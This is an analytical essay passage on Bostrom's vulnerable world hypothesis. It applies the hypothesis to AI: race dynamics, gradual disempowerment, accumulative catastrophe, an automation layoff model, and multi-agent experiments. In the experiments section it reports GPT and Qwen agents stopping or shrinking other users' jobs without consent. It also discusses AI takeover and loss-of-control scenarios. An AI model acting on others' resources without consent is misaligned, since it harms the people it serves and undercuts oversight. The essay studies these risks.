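Ozone depletion is the obvious objection to Bostrom. It had the incentives of a Type-2b vulnerability, and the world was in its semi-anarchic default condition, yet sovereign states fixed the problem through an ordinary treaty with trade sanctions and a modest fund. If that can happen, many small temptations need not end in disaster by default, and a world authority looks like an excessive precaution.

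In a note, Bostrom says that the response to global warming does "not inspire confidence", but that the Montreal Protocol dealt successfully with ozone depletion. He claims that the world has no *reliable* way of solving such problems, which allows for an occasional success. He also points to nuclear weapons, where all sides accepted the danger for decades and still managed only limited disarmament.

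Reliability matters because states would face such problems repeatedly. If they had an 80 per cent chance of solving each one, independently of the others, they would have a 67 per cent chance of failing at least once in five. These figures are illustrative, and a failure would devastate civilization only if the problem were severe enough. The ozone treaty also had several advantages: few producers, affordable substitutes, a leading power that gained by acting alone, and an ozone hole that scientists could photograph. Bostrom deliberately removes most of these advantages in his scenario.

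The problem with this defence is that no successful treaty can count against the category. A Type-2b vulnerability by definition devastates civilization under the default condition, so any problem that sovereign states manage to solve was never one. Researchers can still test how often such problems arise without the good features, but two atmospheric gases are a small sample. Ozone does seem to show that the incentives alone don't determine the outcome. Carbon dioxide shows that states do much worse when stopping is expensive, though its warming of under 3°C is far from the scenario's 15°C.

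### The dangers of the remedy

The dispute would matter less if strong global governance were safe, but Bostrom lists several ways it might not be. A world government would be a single point of failure. If a pernicious ideology or a special interest group captured it, that could be "game over for political progress", since the rulers might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Useful competition and diversity among states could decline. People might see a remote world government as less legitimate than their own, and it might be more prone to bureaucratic sclerosis or drift away from the public interest. Bostrom also lists benefits, including fewer wars and better care of other commons, and declines to say whether they outweigh the risks. He argues that the vulnerable world hypothesis adds a reason in favour of global governance, with a strength roughly proportional to the hypothesis's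 probability.

Bostrom spends little time on the dangers of more governance because he takes them to be well known. The economist Robin Hanson objected to this in 2018, in "Vulnerable World Hypothesis" on Overcoming Bias. Hanson argues that anyone looking for unfamiliar advantages of more governance should look just as hard for unfamiliar drawbacks, and that extreme scenarios are a poor basis for policy, which is the point of the legal saying "bad cases make bad law". An unlikely catastrophe that more governance would prevent has to be weighed against an unlikely one that it would cause, and nobody is good at weighing either.

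The Montreal Protocol carries hardly any of these dangers. It covers a short list of chemicals, members can withdraw, and a captured Ozone Secretariat could do little harm. Because its powers stop at those chemicals, it is safe, but it also offers no protection against the next problem. An institution able to force any state to cooperate on any sufficiently grave danger would need powers worth capturing. Bostrom suggests starting with particular fields where black balls seem most likely, but warns that such patches may be temporary and would cover only some cases.

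## Artificial intelligence: which risks fit the pattern

Bostrom does mention artificial intelligence in his typology, but as a Type-2a danger. He suggests in a note that a race to build machine superintelligence could leave the leading developer to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing the lead to a rival willing to take greater risks. The note belongs to a discussion of the first nuclear test, in which Bostrom imagines that the Manhattan Project's scientists had calculated a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere and needed ten more years to settle the question. He thinks they would have wanted humanity to wait, but might have gone ahead for fear of a German bomb.

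In a hypothetical race, the leading developer thinks its system has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if launched now, and a 1 per cent chance after another year of work. If it waits, a rival will launch first, with a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. Launching now therefore looks safer, although both developers would prefer that everyone waited a year. This is a Type-2a case because a single launch could cause a catastrophe. Millions of customers and investors help fund the race, but only a few companies decide when to launch.

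None of Bostrom's examples of Type-2b involves AI, so the matches below are interpretations, except for the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's own comparison with greenhouse gases.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest match. In its scenario, companies, governments and individuals replace people with AI because the AI is cheaper or better. Eventually people have little influence left over the economy, culture or the state, even though no AI system has seized power.

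The argument starts from why institutions serve people. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people, and Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more. In the United States, pay for labour is about 60 per cent of GDP and consumer spending is about 70 per cent. A government that needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers has a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content. Governments funded by oil revenue can ignore their citizens more easily, and one funded by taxes on AI companies might do the same.

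Firms, governments and individuals each have reasons to rely more on AI. A firm that insists on close human oversight may lose to a competitor that doesn't. AI systems can work without rest, and a firm can copy them for the price of the computing power, without paying a minimum wage or social security contributions. Governments fear falling behind other states, and AI officials don't take bribes or build up a following of their own. Individuals get a patient tutor or companion. Employers and students also have less reason to invest in skills that AI may soon replace, which makes the replacement more likely.

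Critch and Russell told a similar story in *TASRA* (2023), which sorts risks by whose actions cause them, whether those actors are unified and whether they act deliberately. In their "production web", automated companies prefer to trade with each other because it is faster. Eventually the companies need no human workers or customers, and have no commercial reason to protect human well-being.

Gradual disempowerment fits most of the Type-2b definition. Many actors have ordinary reasons to take part, and replacing one person with AI usually does little damage. The first steps may not replace anyone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a paper on how chatbots affect their users' autonomy, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects human values less well, important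 work drifts away from what people want while people are still doing some of it.

The actors are less equal than in the climate example, though, because a large state that automates its army affects the outcome much more than any one driver does. The pressure to take part is also stronger, and closer to Bostrom's "runaway mob", because a firm that gives up AI may go bankrupt, while a driver who gives up the car loses some convenience. The gain from the harmful act grows as AI improves, so even a large increase in people's willingness to hold back might only delay the outcome.

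Whether the result counts as devastation depends on the version. In the milder one, GDP grows quickly and people stay rich through shares or state payments, but they lose their say over what the economy is for. That doesn't meet Bostrom's thresholds for deaths or lost output. It could still count under his phrase "at least as bad as", but someone would have to argue that losing influence is as bad as losing 15 per cent of humanity. The milder version fits the existential-risk hypothesis better, since that covers a permanent blighting of humanity's future. Kulveit and colleagues call the outcome an existential catastrophe. In the harsher version, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities. Enough people could die to pass the threshold while world GDP was still rising.

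The harms also reinforce each other. Companies that grow rich through automation can lobby for laws that favour more of it. If a state responds to unemployment by supporting everyone, its citizens come to depend on it when it no longer needs their taxes. Bostrom's remedy of stronger governance is awkward here because governments cause some of the damage. A world authority would face less military competition than states do now, but it would still have reasons to replace its officials and police with AI.

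### A model of excessive automation

The economists Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) model one part of this story in *The AI Layoff Trap*. In their model, an industry has N identical firms, and each decides what share of its jobs to give to AI. Automating a job saves the firm s, but the displaced worker spends less on the industry's products, and the industry loses sales worth d. The loss falls on all the firms equally, so the one that automated bears only d/N. Each further job is harder to automate than the last, and k measures how quickly the difficulty rises.

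A firm acting alone automates a share (s − d/N)/k of its jobs, whatever the others do. If the firms could bind one another, they would choose (s − d)/k, which is lower. (Neither share can go below zero or above one.)

In the paper's illustrative example, the wage is 1 and AI costs 0.30 per job, so s is 0.70. Displaced workers recover 30 per cent of their lost income, and workers spend half of what they earn on the industry's products, so d is 0.35. With seven firms and k equal to 1, each firm automates 65 per cent of its jobs, although 35 per cent would be best for all of them. Workers' total income falls to 54.5 per cent of its original level, compared with 75.5 per cent at the lower rate. The firms' profits are slightly higher than with no automation, but the gain is only about a quarter of what it would be at the lower rate.

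A monopolist would stop automating at 35 per cent, because it bears the whole loss in sales. More competition and more productive AI both make the problem worse. If every job were equally easy to automate, and each replacement cost the industry more in sales than it saved in wages, the firms would face a prisoner's dilemma. Each would replace its entire workforce, and all would earn less than if none had.

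Some popular remedies don't change the firms' choice. A universal basic income adds the same amount to demand however many jobs a firm automates, and a tax on profits takes the same fraction of whatever the firm earns. Voluntary agreements fail because every firm gains by breaking them. Retraining and employee shareholding help somewhat. Of the six policies that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare, only a tax on each automated task corrects the problem completely. In the example, the tax would be 0.30 per task, the part of the lost sales that falls on other firms. If displaced workers moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little and the tax would have to become a subsidy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note that displaced workers have in the past suffered large and lasting losses of income.

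The model has the incentives of a Type-2b vulnerability, but the damage is much smaller, limited to lower wages and profits in one industry. Firms in the model also have a selfish reason to want the tax, because they need human customers. That reason could disappear under gradual disempowerment. If AI operations bought most of the economy's output, firms would lose little by impoverishing people, and only concern for those people would justify holding back.

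### Harms that interact

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, separates "decisive" catastrophes, caused by a single superintelligent system, from "accumulative" ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions weaken society's ability to recover until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this with greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor but the total may change the climate irreversibly. She also compares it with the build-up of nuclear weapons, which involves only a few states, so her category is wider than Type-2b.

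Her main example is a thought experiment set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. In this scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Fake videos and personalized propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments can't restore order because nobody trusts official information, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

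In "worse global warming", people take the same kind of action for the same kinds of reason, and those actions add up to disaster. Kasirzadeh's perfect storm does not require a shared incentive. Employers cut jobs to save money, governments watch their citizens to keep control, and criminals break into household devices. The cyberattack and bioterrorism in the scenario are malicious, which makes them closer to Type-1. The remedies also differ, since a sturdier electricity grid might prevent the collapse in Kasirzadeh's story without reducing any of the other harms, but would do little about 15°C of warming.

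*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes a related scenario, in which harms from AI interact and together do much more damage than they would separately. Some of these harms are "systemic", meaning they emerge from the actions of many agents and have no single culprit, so the scenario can overlap with Type-2b cases. For example, thousands of separate decisions to automate might cause mass unemployment, and the unemployment might then make people more receptive to propaganda.

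Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that shocks travel fast, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it is weaker evidence that a collapse would be permanent. She also considers the objection that her model is too complex to predict anything. She answers that the complexity is real, and calls for computer simulations and better monitoring.

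### Experiments with AI agents

Researchers can already test what happens when AI agents acting for different people share something scarce. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving every user with teams in which each user had their own agent. The study used 77 scenarios in four settings, usually with 20 runs of each arrangement per scenario. It tested two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), two versions of GPT-5.6 (sol and terra) and Qwen3.8-max, though not every model in every setting.

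The setting most like a commons had 4 to 16 researchers sharing an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Opus 5, a single agent achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result, while separate agents achieved 30 per cent when they could message one another and 7 per cent when they couldn't. The figures for Sonnet 5 were 32, 12 and 2 per cent.

Teams also did worse in the other three settings:

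- When programmers' agents competed to get code merged before a deadline, Opus 5 teams achieved 81 per cent of the best possible value, against 92 per cent for one agent.
- At a fully booked clinic, where information about urgent patients arrived in pieces, GPT-5.6-sol teams succeeded in 56.9 per cent of cases, against 92.6 per cent for one agent.
- When personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip, one agent honoured a user's particular request about twice as often as a team did.

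Greed explains little of this. Hardin's herdsmen ruin the pasture because each gains by using more of it, whereas many of these agents failed to use what they had. As computing teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Larger teams also used more of the budget on work they never finished. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, but the runs in which this happened usually scored higher.

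Simple changes greatly improved the teams' results. Computing teams of four and eight agents outperformed the single agent when a team leader was told to rank jobs by value. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, compared with 84.3 per cent for one agent. Separate agents can therefore do well under good rules, though Paliskara and colleagues warn that real shared workspaces may have no leader. Their single agent is also an idealised model of central government, since it receives everyone's requests directly and has no interests of its own.

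Copies of one AI model may make the same mistake together, a problem human crowds have less often. In another experiment, reported in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents with identical instructions could finish at most eight jobs, and only by splitting up between two services. They couldn't see one another's choices. In some cases all nine chose the service that shared evidence had shown to be usable, and they completed fewer jobs than they would have averaged by choosing at random with the best odds. But if a developer trained a widely used model to show restraint, all its copies might hold back together as well.

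These simulations can't show whether AI will devastate civilization. They involve a few dozen agents at most and contain no elections, courts or bankruptcies. *Worse Together* also builds conflict into each scenario, so its results don't show how often agents will clash in ordinary use. And people who kept losing appointments or computing time would presumably change the rules.

### Where governments could intervene

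Only a few companies train the most capable models, much as a few chemical companies once made nearly all the world's CFCs. A government can set conditions for these companies without regulating every user. That approach suits the race to superintelligence, where the companies make the dangerous decision. Kasirzadeh recommends centralized controls for decisive risks, similar to those on nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she recommends a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do.

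The comparison with CFCs is weaker for gradual disempowerment. Chemical companies could sell a less harmful substitute that did the same job, but here the harm comes from AI doing its job well. Kulveit and colleagues stress that society can drift away from human interests even if every AI system follows its instructions. A safety test before release would not detect this drift. Rules for developers would have to limit or tax ordinary use of AI, which customers would resist.

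Downloadable models spread the decision further. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with suitable hardware can run or modify the model, and the developer can't recall it. Governments would then have to act where people use AI. This may be more practical than it sounds, because an employer that has replaced most of its staff is easy to find and can be taxed afterwards. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, lists some options for voters. They could ban AI from critical sectors, or license AI-run companies to grow only as they prove trustworthy. They could also require developers to vary their training methods, so that AI systems don't all end up with the same goals.

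Kulveit and colleagues want governments and researchers to start by measuring the problem. They suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, and tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes as a share of the total. They also propose mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI ownership of assets, and taxes on AI revenue to subsidize human participation. To strengthen people's influence, they suggest faster democratic procedures and AI delegates that represent individuals faithfully.

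"Gradual Disempowerment" predicts that limits on AI will mostly serve as stopgaps. The more profit a rule costs firms, the more they gain by evading it, and if one country holds back alone, the strongest economies may end up belonging to states whose citizens have the least power. According to the paper, "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping people's gradual loss of power.

### Objections to gradual disempowerment

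Some critics doubt that the process would get so far. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group assume that AI will progress without interruption and that people will fail to challenge it. The first assumption looks reasonable at the moment, but the second is more doubtful, since workers who lose their jobs can still vote. Kulveit and colleagues argue that resistance might fail because the companies profiting from AI would use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion.

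The forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that such scenarios are ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend. It also asks why people couldn't deal with the problems as they emerge, since it is an AI takeover or a coup that might leave no time to respond. A slow process does give more warning, but rapid growth could hide the loss of influence, and people might lose the bargaining power to reverse it before it became obvious. "Worse global warming" has a similar delay between cause and visible harm.

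People might also keep their influence by owning shares in AI companies, but Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of English landowners, who held most of the wealth when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Laws could protect human property, but somebody has to enforce them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that once people have no leverage left, the enforcer must be another AI or a constraint built into the AI itself. Either way, people would depend on how well those systems were designed.

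The forum post's most basic objection is that handing decisions to AI may be good, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and a well-aligned AI might give them more effective control over their circumstances. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) supports part of this with a framework in which humanity keeps control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI.

In a LessWrong discussion, *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's co-authors replied to a related criticism by saying that even if everyone had a perfectly loyal AI representative, the representatives might not solve collective action problems in people's favour. The co-author was unsure, and said it depends on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. For example, AI diplomats might end an arms race between their states, or they might rush to make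 binding threats first.

There is a little evidence on this question. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) describes an experiment in which small language models competed for a limited resource without knowing its capacity or how many rivals they had. Greater sophistication helped or harmed the group depending on how much capacity there was per agent. But those agents decided independently, whereas diplomats could negotiate.
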